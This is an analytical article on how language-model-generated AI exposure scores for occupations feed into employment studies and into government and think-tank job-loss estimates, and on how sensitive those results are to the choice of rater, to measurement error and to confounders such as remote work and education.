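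The firm-level estimates have also become less secure. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that these estimates still point in the same direction but became more sensitive to the choice of specification after they improved the data processing. Among other changes, they matched occupations better and filled in missing occupation codes from workers' other records. About 30 percent of the sample had no job title.

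The finding is narrower than many headlines about AI and jobs suggest, because it concerns workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers, not because more of them left. Base pay hardly changed with exposure.

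A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that new graduates with the most exposed college majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Graduates' earnings can fall this way even if pay within each occupation stays the same, as when someone who would have become a programmer takes a job in a shop.

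### How well the payroll result holds up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, at firms in the data since 2018.

| Control | Relative change (percentage points) | Standard error |
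|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two interpretations. If the pandemic harmed the skills of recent graduates, education is a rival explanation and the smaller estimate is better. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has a degree share above 35 percent, which leaves few pairs of equally educated occupations with very different exposure to compare.

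The groups also didn't move in parallel before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom. The other 17 points came mostly after ChatGPT's release and took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. A return to normal wouldn't explain that further fall, but it could still have a cause other than AI that particularly affects young office workers.

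The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate included zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

The researchers repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures, including the ability-based scores of Felten and colleagues and scores from Copilot conversations. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13 percent with each of them, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of GPT-4's labels. However, none of the five comes from a newer language model applying the 2023 rubric, which is the substitution that Yin and colleagues find so disruptive. The measures also share a broad distinction between office work and manual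 work, which helps explain why the result holds across them and why it is hard to attribute to AI rather than to something else about office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard another result as their most direct evidence on how AI might reduce employment. They used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do the work (automation) from those where Claude mostly assists. In a regression that included automation, assistance and overall use, each standard deviation of automation was associated with about 10 percent lower employment among the youngest workers, while assistance had no significant relationship with their employment. Education or remote work alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But Claude sorted the conversations into the two kinds, so this test also depends on a language model's judgement.

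### When a coefficient is 2.4 times as large

Yin and colleagues used their replacement ratings in a difference-in-differences analysis to see how much the results depend on the rater. In the analysis of individual workers, the size of the coefficient differed 2.4-fold between models. In the county analysis, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings but positive and insignificant with another's. The difference in size could be much less serious than the change of sign.

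A coefficient is a change per unit of score, so it depends on how widely a rater spreads the scores. If two raters put occupations in the same order and at the same relative distances, but one uses a wider range, that rater's scores will give a coefficient closer to zero.

| Occupation | Change in employment | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nurse | −2% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
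| Accountant | −4% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coefficient per unit of score | | −20% | −10% |
| Coefficient per standard deviation | | −1.6% | −1.6% |

Rater B's scores have twice the spread, so their coefficient is half as large, but both sets of scores predict the same change for every occupation. If $\beta$ is the coefficient on one rater's scores $S_o$, and another rater's scores equal $k + cS_o$ with $c$ positive, the coefficient on the second rater's scores is $\beta/c$, whatever the value of $k$. Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation, which economists call standardising, removes the difference in units.

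A 2.4-fold gap could therefore mean that the models' scores lead to different conclusions about which occupations lost jobs to AI, or only that one model's scores vary 2.4 times as much as another's. The paper's abstract gives the ratio but not whether the scores were standardised. If they weren't, the ratio isn't evidence that the choice of rater changes conclusions about the labour market.

But standardising doesn't always make estimates agree. Yin and Ogut report effects per standard deviation for scores based on chat records. One standard deviation of exposure lowers employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer data from Claude and by 0.22 with the latest. Since the unit is the same, the difference must come from changes in how occupations compare with each other. These scores depend on who uses Claude as well as on a rubric, so they don't show how much ratings from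 different models would vary.

For the county estimates to change sign, the models' scores must have put the counties in a different order or at different relative distances from each other. A difference in units could not have caused the change, because multiplying scores by a positive number never reverses a coefficient. A county's exposure is usually the average score of its jobs, and many counties have a similar mix of jobs, so small differences in scores can reverse their order. For example, two counties might be identical except that a tenth of the workers are accountants in one and teachers in the other. If one model scores accountants at 0.6 and teachers at 0.4, the first county is more exposed by 0.02. If another model scores them at 0.4 and 0.5, the second county is more exposed by 0.01. If the first county then loses jobs, exposure would appear harmful with the first model and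 beneficial with the second.

Even so, a significant negative estimate and an insignificant positive one may be consistent with each other. For example, a true effect of −1 would be compatible with both an estimate of −2 with a margin of error of 1.9, which is significant, and an estimate of 0.5 with a margin of error of 3, which is not. The county result shows that a researcher's main finding can depend on the rater, but whether the estimates contradict each other depends on the size of the difference between them and the margin of error of that difference.

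### Errors that do more than blur

In the simplest case, errors in exposure scores are random. If the score is $S = E + u$, where $E$ is true exposure and $u$ is unrelated to anything else, the estimate in a large sample approaches

$$\hat\beta \;\rightarrow\; \beta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E)}{\operatorname{Var}(E) + \operatorname{Var}(u)}$$

Random error in the scores shrinks an estimated effect to a fraction of its true size, and that fraction is the reliability of the scores. With a reliability of 0.75, a true effect of −0.20 would appear as −0.15. Random error doesn't create effects, so a researcher who finds one can be fairly confident of its direction.

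Economists call an error "non-classical" when it is related to the true value or to other variables in the analysis. Language models' labels can hardly avoid this. If a task is truly exposed, a yes-or-no label can only be right or too low, and if it isn't, the label can only be right or too high. The error therefore depends on the truth. Yin and Ogut write the score as $S = \lambda E + v$, where $v$ is unrelated to $E$, and show that the estimate approaches

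$$\hat\beta \;\rightarrow\; \beta \times \frac{\lambda\kappa}{\lambda^2\kappa + 1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the formula for random error. If $\lambda$ is 2 and there is almost no random error, the estimate is half the true effect, as with rater B above. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the estimate can be up to twice the true effect, so non-classical error can make effects look larger as well as smaller.

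This formula still preserves the sign as long as $\lambda$ is positive. But a false effect can appear when $v$ is related to other causes of the outcome. Suppose a model overrates the exposure of jobs that people can do from home, and employers cut hiring for those jobs after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. The coefficient would be negative even if AI had no effect, and more data would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

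A rater's average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) summarises a proof by Ludwig and co-authors that errors related to the other variables in a regression bias its estimates, however small the average error is. A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses a drug trial in which the true effect on adverse events is 1.0. An annotator who labelled those events with random mistakes produced an estimate of 0.62. Another annotator was more accurate overall but undercounted the events among treated patients, and the estimate fell to 0.37. These errors were in the outcome rather than the exposure score, but the same reasoning applies to both. A model that agrees with people on 90 percent of tasks could be a worse choice for an employment study than one that agrees on 80 percent, if the first model's mistakes are concentrated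 in a particular kind of job.

### Two British tests with nine raters

Henseke and colleagues ran each of their labour market analyses nine times, once with each language model's ratings. They used percentile ranks, so differences in units can't explain differences between the results. The estimates below compare occupations about 50 percentiles apart, and a value of −0.02 means roughly 2 percent lower.

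| | Hourly pay | New job adverts | New job adverts, controlling for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine estimates | −0.020 | −0.147 | +0.094 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.023 to −0.018 | −0.185 to −0.117 | −0.015 to +0.167 |
| Standard error, including disagreement between raters | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Share of the uncertainty due to raters | 5% | 92% | 98% |

The pay analysis uses data on 279,709 employees in the UK Labour Force Survey from 2017 to early 2026. Relative to 2022, hourly pay in more exposed occupations was about 2 percent lower in the years after ChatGPT. All nine estimates are negative and statistically significant, so the choice of model would not have changed the direction or significance of the result.

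Yet agreement between raters doesn't show that AI caused the result. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was 0.027 wider in 2017–2019 than in 2022, so it was already narrowing before ChatGPT. It stayed level in 2023, then was 0.017 narrower than in 2022 by 2024 and 0.037 narrower by 2025. Henseke and colleagues point out that this later narrowing fits the gradual spread of AI better than a sudden change at ChatGPT's release. But it also looks like the earlier trend resuming after a pause.

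The choice of rater can matter even when every estimate has the same sign. In a smaller sample of 6,928 British workers from the Skills and Employment Surveys, the nine pay estimates ranged from −0.065 to −0.038, and four were statistically significant. The pay data were the same for all nine, so whether a researcher with one rater reported a finding would have depended on which rater they used.

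The advert counts come from the Office for National Statistics. New adverts for exposed occupations fell after 2022 whichever of the nine raters was used, again after an earlier decline. Henseke and colleagues then allowed adverts to follow a different path in occupations where more people work from home. With this control, seven raters gave positive and significant estimates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, either of which an economist might reasonably have chosen, gave small negative ones.

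The overlap between remote work and exposure explains much of this instability. Controlling for remote work is sensible, but it can turn a small disagreement between raters into a large one. Remote work and exposure correlate at 0.82 across occupations, so remote work accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure ($0.82^2 = 0.67$). Suppose a quarter of the variation in one rater's scores is error unrelated to remote work. After the control removes two-thirds of the variation, that error makes up 25 of the remaining 33 percentage points, and the regression mostly compares occupations on the rater's mistakes. If averaging ratings reduced the error to 4 percent of the variation, it would make up only about an eighth of what remains.

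The last row of the table shows the share of uncertainty due to raters. It is 92 percent for adverts without the remote-work control, even though all nine estimates are clearly negative, because the other source of uncertainty, sampling error, appears to be tiny in a dataset with over a million cells. But sampling error is probably larger than reported. Exposure varies only between occupations, while the standard errors treat each combination of occupation and local area as separate evidence. If demand for web designers falls everywhere at once, for example, the same fall appears in hundreds of local areas. Some of the seven positive results reported as significant might therefore not be significant.

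### Whether the scores stand in for something else

Remote work is also a rival explanation in the United States. Lambert and Schindler argue that exposure scores don't isolate AI, because exposed jobs are also the ones people can do from home. Henseke and colleagues report that remote work, not AI exposure, accounts for the decline in early-career hiring in their data. Working from home might discourage firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance.

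Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found that exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. But Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and defined "junior" by role, while the payroll study defined it by age. Payroll records are better evidence of who has a job than self-written profiles, but these records overrepresent large firms, so neither dataset is clearly the better guide to the whole country.

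Jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, offer a more direct test, since remote work can't have changed them much. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in occupations unsuited to remote work also grew more slowly where exposure was higher. This is the best evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. But few of these occupations are in the most exposed quintile, and tellers and file clerks were losing work to ordinary software long before ChatGPT.

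A broader objection is that the scores mostly measure how much a job involves thinking rather than manual work. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares scores for 773 occupations with an index of cognitive ability. The index correlates at 0.85 with the scores of Felten and colleagues and at 0.70 with GPT-4's scores. Higher exposure on both measures is associated with higher wages, but with lower wages once Rai controls for cognitive content. The same control nearly eliminates a well-known divergence in wages before ChatGPT.

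We should expect exposure scores to overlap with cognitive content, since language models can do cognitive work but not physical work. Felten and colleagues' score averages over the abilities an occupation requires, so its high correlation with an index of cognitive ability is almost automatic. GPT-4's scores have a correlation of 0.70 with the index, which leaves about half of their variation unexplained. Rai's claim that the scores "re-label" cognitive content is therefore too strong for GPT-4. The practical warning still holds, because if pay for cognitive work changed after 2022 for any reason, a regression on exposure scores would show it as an effect of AI.

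This short working paper has one author, and its wage results need replication, but they fit evidence from other outcomes. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu finds that exposed occupations have better working conditions. With GPT-4's scores, this association becomes indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for physical demands, preparation and wages. The payroll estimate also halves when the researchers control for education.

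Webb's exposure score is built in another way, from patents. In Rai's data it has almost no correlation with cognitive content (0.13), and its wage associations don't reverse. But it is also uncorrelated with the other two exposure scores (0.03 and −0.03), and two uncorrelated measures can't both be good measures of the same thing. A study that replaces one with the other is therefore measuring something different, even if both are called "AI exposure". Rai acknowledges that independence from cognitive content doesn't make the patent score valid. In the American survey of AI use, the patent score was much worse than GPT-4's zeta scores at predicting which occupations use AI.

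### What the remedies assume

Northwestern University reports that Yin and colleagues want every study that uses AI-generated scores to publish results from several models. This takes little extra work, because researchers can rerun the same analysis with each model's ratings. The results show readers whether a conclusion depends on the choice of rater, provided the study includes models whose ratings might differ. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all the advert estimates would have been positive.

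Readers also need a summary of the separate estimates. Henseke and colleagues average the nine coefficients and calculate the uncertainty with a formula that Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

$$V = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

Here $m$ is the number of raters, $W$ is the average sampling variance of the separate estimates, and $B$ is the variance between them. For adverts with the remote-work control, $W$ is about 0.00009 and $B$ about 0.0042. The total variance is 0.0048, which gives a standard error of 0.069, more than seven times the typical standard error for a single rater. A result that looks precise with one model is therefore compatible with no relationship once the variance between raters is included.

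The formula strictly requires the nine ratings to resemble random draws from a known distribution. They don't, because the researchers chose the models and several are versions of the same product. Henseke and colleagues therefore present the pooled uncertainty as a rough summary and publish the full range beside it.

Averaging coefficients also doesn't correct for random error in the ratings. If each of nine raters has a reliability of 0.75, each estimate shrinks from −0.20 to about −0.15, and so does their average. Averaging the ratings first and then running a single regression reduces this shrinkage, because the average rating has a reliability of 0.96 and the estimate would be about −0.19. But a single regression doesn't show how much the raters disagree, so it makes sense to do both.

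A more ambitious approach estimates each rater's errors and removes them. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines ratings from four language models with the ability-based scores of Felten and colleagues into a corrected score. Each occupation's corrected score has a margin of only about 1.2 percent either way. No one has observed the true scores, so such a narrow margin must depend on assumptions about how the raters' errors are related. The corrected score correlates at 0.96 with scores from single language models and at 0.07 with Webb's. If the language models and the crowd workers behind the Felten scores share a mistaken belief about AI, the corrected score will probably contain it too.

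Only outside information can remove a shared error. Egami and co-authors, and Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, have developed methods that use a small sample of carefully checked labels to correct a much larger set from a model. In a simple version, each task gets the value

$$\tilde H_i = M_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi}\,(H_i - M_i)$$

where $M_i$ is the model's label, $H_i$ is the checked label, $R_i$ is 1 if the task is in the checked sample and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability that a task was chosen for checking. Suppose researchers check a tenth of tasks at random. Unchecked tasks keep the model's label. If the model labelled a checked task 0 and the correct label is 1, the task gets a value of 10, because it also represents about nine similar mistakes among the tasks nobody checked. The value is absurd for one task, but the average over all tasks is correct except for sampling error.

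A regression on exposure needs further corrections because values like 10 would exaggerate how much the scores vary. The same principle applies. Researchers must choose the checked tasks at random with known probabilities, but the model's errors don't have to be random or small. The resulting estimates are less precise, especially when the checked sample is small or the model makes many mistakes.

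For exposure, the harder requirement is that the checked labels are right. These methods suit questions that a careful reader can answer, such as whether a news article mentions a strike. Human ratings of exposure are opinions, so correcting GPT-4's scores with them would only produce the estimate that human raters would have given.

Timed trials on a random sample of tasks would provide better labels, but they would be expensive. With 500 trials spread over about a thousand occupations, most occupations would have no measured task. The trials might still show whether models systematically overrate certain kinds of work, but the corrected employment estimates could have wide margins of error. Even perfect scores would leave the problem of remote work and education, because they would correct the measurement of exposure but not the comparison between occupations.

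## How the numbers enter government reports and public debate

Government agencies and think tanks use exposure scores mainly to tell people which occupations AI is likely to affect and to estimate how many jobs it could eliminate. Identifying the occupations requires only that the scores rank them correctly, but estimating job losses also depends on the level of exposure and on what employers do with the time AI saves.

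### Official rankings in the United States

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics added a table of AI exposure to its ten-year employment projections. The table sorts 831 occupations into four categories, from low to very high. The agency combined five published sources instead of rating occupations itself, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three sources estimate what AI could do: the ability-based scores of Felten and colleagues, the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and a set by Eisfeldt and co-authors, who gave the 2023 rubric to the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, are based on what people ask Claude and Copilot to do. Language models did some or all of the rating or sorting for every source except the ability-based scores.

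The sources use different scales, so the bureau converted each score to a percentile rank within its source. Scores were missing for 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source, and the bureau predicted them from the other data. For each occupation, it then took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median rank across the two usage sources. A clustering algorithm used these two medians to sort the occupations into four groups.

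Using ranks is sensible, because language models disagree more about the level of exposure than about the order of jobs. But the five sources are less independent than they look. Eisfeldt and co-authors reused the 2023 rubric, and Anthropic's measure counts use only for tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed in 2023, so *GPTs are GPTs* influences three of the five. If the two theoretical sources that use its rubric rank an occupation at 0.80 and 0.84, and the ability-based scores rank it at 0.40, the median is 0.80. It would still be 0.80 if the ability-based rank were 0.10, so the third source can't correct a mistake that the other two share.

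The bureau warns that the categories don't forecast employment, wages, productivity or adoption, or estimate how many workers AI will replace. The categories are also relative, so if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, each occupation would stay in the same category. The bureau adds that the theoretical sources describe AI as of mid-2023 at the latest, and that a language model's classifications depend on the model and the prompt.

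TechInformed kept most of these warnings in its coverage and compared the categories with the bureau's projections. Customer service representatives and web developers are among the 206 occupations with very high exposure. By 2035, the bureau expects employment to fall by 5 percent for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers. It expects the number of data scientists to grow by 35 percent, partly because of demand for AI systems, and the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28 percent, which it attributes to automated phone systems.

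In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it uses exposure estimates to decide which tasks and occupations its staff should research first. Staff then adjust a projection only where they find "convincing evidence for a change", rather than using a formula to turn exposure into job losses. If a language model overrates an occupation's exposure, the main effect is that an analyst loses some time researching it.

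This caution also carries a risk, because the method assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past, and the bureau acknowledges that AI might break this pattern. If it does, an agency that waits for convincing evidence will publish projections that are too optimistic for some jobs, although it can revise them every year.

### When the same prompt gave different scores

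The UK Standard Skills Classification, which Skills England published in April 2026, lists 3,350 occupational skills and scores how important they are in each occupation. A language model produces these scores in much the same way as exposure scores, by reading short descriptions and returning a number. The methodology, *Appendix B* (2026), reports that repeated runs of the same prompt gave different scores, even with GPT-5.4.

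The developers traced this problem to the question they had asked. Occupational groups are broad, and a skill can be vital in some of a group's jobs and irrelevant in others. For example, a programming language might be essential to the 10 percent of software developers who use it. A model asked for a single importance score could reasonably answer 10 or 90. The developers therefore asked for two numbers: the probability that a job in the group requires the skill, and the skill's importance where it does. The new scores were much more consistent between runs and correlated better with a sample of independent evaluations.

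Exposure rubrics often combine questions in a similar way. For instance, the 2023 rubric's E2 label requires a model to judge both what software someone could build and how much time it would save. The two exposure studies in which models agreed most closely both split the question into parts, which fits Skills England's experience.

The developers also compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-4.1 on a sample, found the newer model noticeably more accurate, and regenerated all the links between occupations and skills. They advise against reusing one of their prompts from May 2024 because current models could do better with an improved one.

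### How others use the ILO's method

The International Labour Organization's index has the advantage of starting from ratings by workers and experts, and other bodies have adopted it. The Greater London Authority (2026) chose the 2025 version for its study of how generative AI could affect demand for labour. The study discusses the factors that will shape adoption and employment separately from the exposure estimates.

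*The public sector in the age of Gen AI*, a report by the consultancy Roland Berger, uses the International Labour Organization (ILO) method, which assesses a job by the average exposure of its tasks and by how much that exposure varies between tasks. The variation matters because jobs with the same average can differ. A clerk whose tasks all score about 0.6 has no unexposed work to fall back on, whereas a manager with half the tasks at 0.9 and half at 0.3 does.

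Roland Berger then describes jobs with high exposure and low variation as "likely to be fully automated". On this basis, it estimates that generative AI could automate 7.45 percent of public sector jobs worldwide, or 26 million positions. The scores can identify jobs where full automation is more plausible than elsewhere, but they don't show that it is likely. A government would still have to buy the systems, trust them with official records and decide not to keep the clerks for other work.

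### The Senate staff report and its 97 million jobs

In October 2025, a much larger number appeared in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, a report by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's ranking member, had asked his staff to study how AI and automation could affect workers. The staff used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 O\*NET tasks from 774 occupations by whether AI could automate each task within ten years, and if so, whether fully, partially or only with a person in the loop. "AI" included automated machines as well as language models.

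The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the occupation's employment in 2023. The estimates added up to 97 million jobs displaced over ten years, including those of 89 percent of fast food and counter workers, 64 percent of accountants and 47 percent of truck drivers.

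The staff cite *GPTs are GPTs* as the research they built on, but that 2023 study is about whether a language model can halve the time a task takes, which a researcher can check with a stopwatch. The staff asked whether some kind of machine will have automated the task by 2035, so their estimates can't be checked until then. Their wider definition of AI explains why fast food workers are at the top of their list, although short-order cooks had no exposed tasks in the 2023 study.

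The staff don't give a formula for converting scores into displaced employees, which makes this the least clear step. In the newsletter Faster, Please!, the author suspects they assumed that if AI could do 60 or 70 percent of a job's tasks, 60 or 70 percent of the workers would be displaced, but admits that this could be wrong. If it is right, and partial automation counts as half, an occupation in which AI could do half of every task would lose half its workers, even though every task still needs a person.

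The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in the same occupations as the Senate report, over almost the same decade, with very different results. The bureau projects a loss of 141,800 customer service representative jobs, while the Senate report puts the number that AI and automation would replace at 2,462,167, about 17 times as many. Yet the bureau also puts this occupation in its highest exposure category. The two numbers differ mainly because the bureau expects technology to progress as it has in the past, while the Senate staff describe a future in which companies automate aggressively.

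The staff's account of their method doesn't mention human raters, a second model or a repeated run. They do caution that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". But their tables give losses to the nearest job (3,310,372 for fast food and counter workers), which is more precise than four broad categories can support.

News coverage of the Senate Democrats' report kept some of its caveats. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) mentioned that the analysis was based on ChatGPT but left out the staff's statement about its uncertainty. Fortune's *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone* (Fore, 2025) kept "could" in the headline, but a photo caption described nursing and fast food jobs as "set to get slashed by AI".

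Critics on both the right and the left have faulted the report. Rinehart (2025), writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, commends the staff for their "pioneering use of ChatGPT" but finds serious problems with the report and its proposed robot tax. From the left, LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse* objects that ChatGPT was the key source for the 97 million figure, and that such numbers help the AI industry promote its products. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 complains that the staff used ChatGPT instead of real data and didn't speak to workers facing displacement.

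The last complaint is partly unfair, since the task list and the employment figures are real data. But the judgement that connects them came from one model. Talking to fast food workers and their employers would at least have shown which tasks people had already tried and failed to automate.

### The Tony Blair Institute and its critics

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, had already used GPT-4 in a similar way. In July 2024 it published *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, which estimated that AI could save about a fifth of public sector workers' time. The researchers first had GPT-4 categorise each of 19,281 O\*NET tasks by features that affect whether AI can do it, then put this assessment into a second prompt to the same model.

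One justification for the method is that it draws on "the wisdom of the crowd", because a language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing. But a crowd's mistakes cancel out only if they are independent, and much of what people write about AI repeats what others have written.

*AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, published by the news site 404 Media, drew attention to the method and quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who compared the procedure to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) adds her objection that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways doesn't make the results reliable, and notes that several outlets had reported the findings without mentioning ChatGPT.

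The institute replied to PC Gamer that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It said it had refined its rubric on about 200 tasks, comparing the answers with expert assessments and published experiments such as Noy and Zhang's study of writing tasks, before applying the rubric to the full list. It also pointed out that Blair had told his audience that such figures have "no definitive precision".

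PC Gamer changed its headline to say that the institute had trained its own version of ChatGPT. The institute had used the word "trained", but it then described giving the model a rubric in a prompt, which doesn't change the model. A reader of the headline could easily think the institute had built a specialised system that learned from measured time savings.

The institute also compared its results with an experiment on consulting work. For two related occupations, GPT-4 estimated savings of 24.7 percent (management analysts) and 19.5 percent (project management specialists), which the institute calls very close to the measured result. This is better evidence than most think tanks provide, but it covers only two office occupations out of more than 900. The researchers had also used published experiments to help tune the rubric, which makes agreement with such experiments a weaker test.

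Bender is right that a second prompt to the same model isn't independent evidence. But the Magic 8 ball comparison goes too far, because random answers wouldn't predict where people use AI, and GPT-4's 2023 scores account for up to half of the variation in adoption between American occupations. The criticism applies better to the size of the estimate, because a ranking that predicts adoption doesn't establish that AI would save public servants a fifth of their time, rather than a tenth or a third.

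Even a correct estimate of the time saved wouldn't determine the number of jobs. The institute wrote that a saving of 1 percent of GDP could pay for about a third more staff in the National Health Service, or that the government could "alternatively" shrink the public sector workforce by about a sixth. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, told civil servants that the move "would cost 1.15m jobs" over two parliaments. 80 Level's *An absurd report uses ChatGPT* went further, saying that the paper concludes that a substantial part of the workforce will be fired, although the paper presented job cuts as one of two options.

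### IPPR and the eight million

A few months earlier, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, had published its own estimates in *Transformed by AI* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2024). The paper assesses 22,000 tasks and finds that existing generative AI could heavily affect 11 percent of them. If organisations connected AI to their databases and let it place orders or make bookings, the share would be 59 percent. This distinction resembles the one between E1 and E2 in the 2023 rubric.

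IPPR's press release *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024) describes testing whether a person could do each task "50% more quickly" with AI's help, but does not identify who or what applied the test. The wording is also ambiguous. Someone who works 50 percent faster saves a third of the time, whereas the 2023 rubric requires a saving of half. A task that takes 60 minutes without AI and 40 with it would pass IPPR's test, read literally, but fail the 2023 rubric.

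Jung and Srinivasa Desikan didn't predict eight million job losses. They modelled three scenarios for the deeper integration of AI:

| Scenario | Jobs lost | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 7.9 million | None |
| Central | 4.4 million | 6.3% |
| Full augmentation | None | 13% |

All three scenarios, including the one with no job losses, use the same exposure estimate. The scenarios differ in what employers and governments choose to do, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wrote the report to influence those choices.

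IPPR nevertheless put the worst case in the headline of its release, qualified by "up to" and "unless government acts". The release describes 11 percent of tasks as "exposed" to AI now but refers to "AI doing 59 per cent of tasks" in the second wave, which is a different claim from AI helping a person do them faster. Jung said in the release that "a jobs apocalypse is not inevitable". The headline of Fortune's *AI apocalypse could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K* (2024) repeats "apocalypse" and the worst case but omits "not inevitable". The article does report the shares of tasks.

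With a later report, the press alone turned a claim about tasks into one about jobs. The think tank IPPR headlined its release, *Revealed*, with the claim that two in three white-collar tasks are exposed to AI. Morning Star's headline, *AI to replace up to 70% of computer-reliant jobs, report warns*, changed tasks to jobs and exposure to replacement. The article's first sentence is milder, referring to jobs being "replaced or significantly transformed".

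### From time saved to jobs lost

A simple formula shows what a think tank has to assume to get from exposure to a number of jobs:

$$\text{jobs lost} = N \times s \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers, $s$ is the share of their time that AI saves, and $d$ is the share of the saved time that employers turn into job cuts. A language model can estimate $s$, accurately or not, but $d$ has to come from another source.

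The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) is unusually open about how it converts time savings into job losses. Using the same method as in July, the institute estimates that AI could save 23.8 percent of private sector time, equivalent to about 6 million jobs in a workforce of nearly 25 million. In its most likely scenario, employers turn a quarter of the savings into job cuts, which gives $25 \times 0.238 \times 0.25$, or about 1.5 million jobs lost. Its scenarios range from 1 to 3 million.

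The institute bases the quarter on other studies and on how firms have reacted to falling demand in recessions. Recessions may be a poor guide, because customers buy less during them, while cheaper production can lead customers to buy more. A quarter would be too high if customers do buy more, and too low if firms adopt AI mainly to cut their wage bills.

Any error in the model's estimate of $s$ also changes the result by the same proportion. If another model had estimated savings half as large, the result would have been about 750,000 jobs. A difference that large is realistic, since among three newer models using the 2023 rubric, the highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. A range of scenarios for $d$ doesn't show this uncertainty if they all use the same model's ratings.

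| Estimate | Exposure | Share that becomes job losses | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute, most likely scenario | 23.8% of private sector time | A quarter | 1.5 million |
| IPPR, worst case | 59% of tasks | All jobs at risk | 7.9 million |
| IPPR, central scenario | 59% of tasks | Just over half of jobs at risk | 4.4 million |
| Senate staff (United States) | A score for each occupation | Not stated | 97 million |

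The first three rows cover the same country in the same year, and much of the difference between them comes from the third column. Readers who see only the last column could mistake this difference for a disagreement about what AI can do.

These totals also don't subtract the jobs that AI creates. The Tony Blair Institute expects most displaced workers to find other work, so that AI raises unemployment by only the low hundreds of thousands at its peak. It also expects the losses to be spread over decades, with between 60,000 and 275,000 people a year losing their jobs to AI at the peak. Britain averaged 450,000 redundancies a year over the previous decade. A headline about the report could accurately give either 3 million lost jobs or 275,000 a year.

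### The 2023 scores in other years and countries

Most of these documents use the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* in some form. IPPR cited the finding that 19 percent of workers have at least half their tasks "impacted". The Senate staff cited the *Science* version's figure of 46 percent of jobs, but attributed the effect to future language models instead of software built around them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used the scores as an input in 2026, three years after GPT-4 generated the labels.

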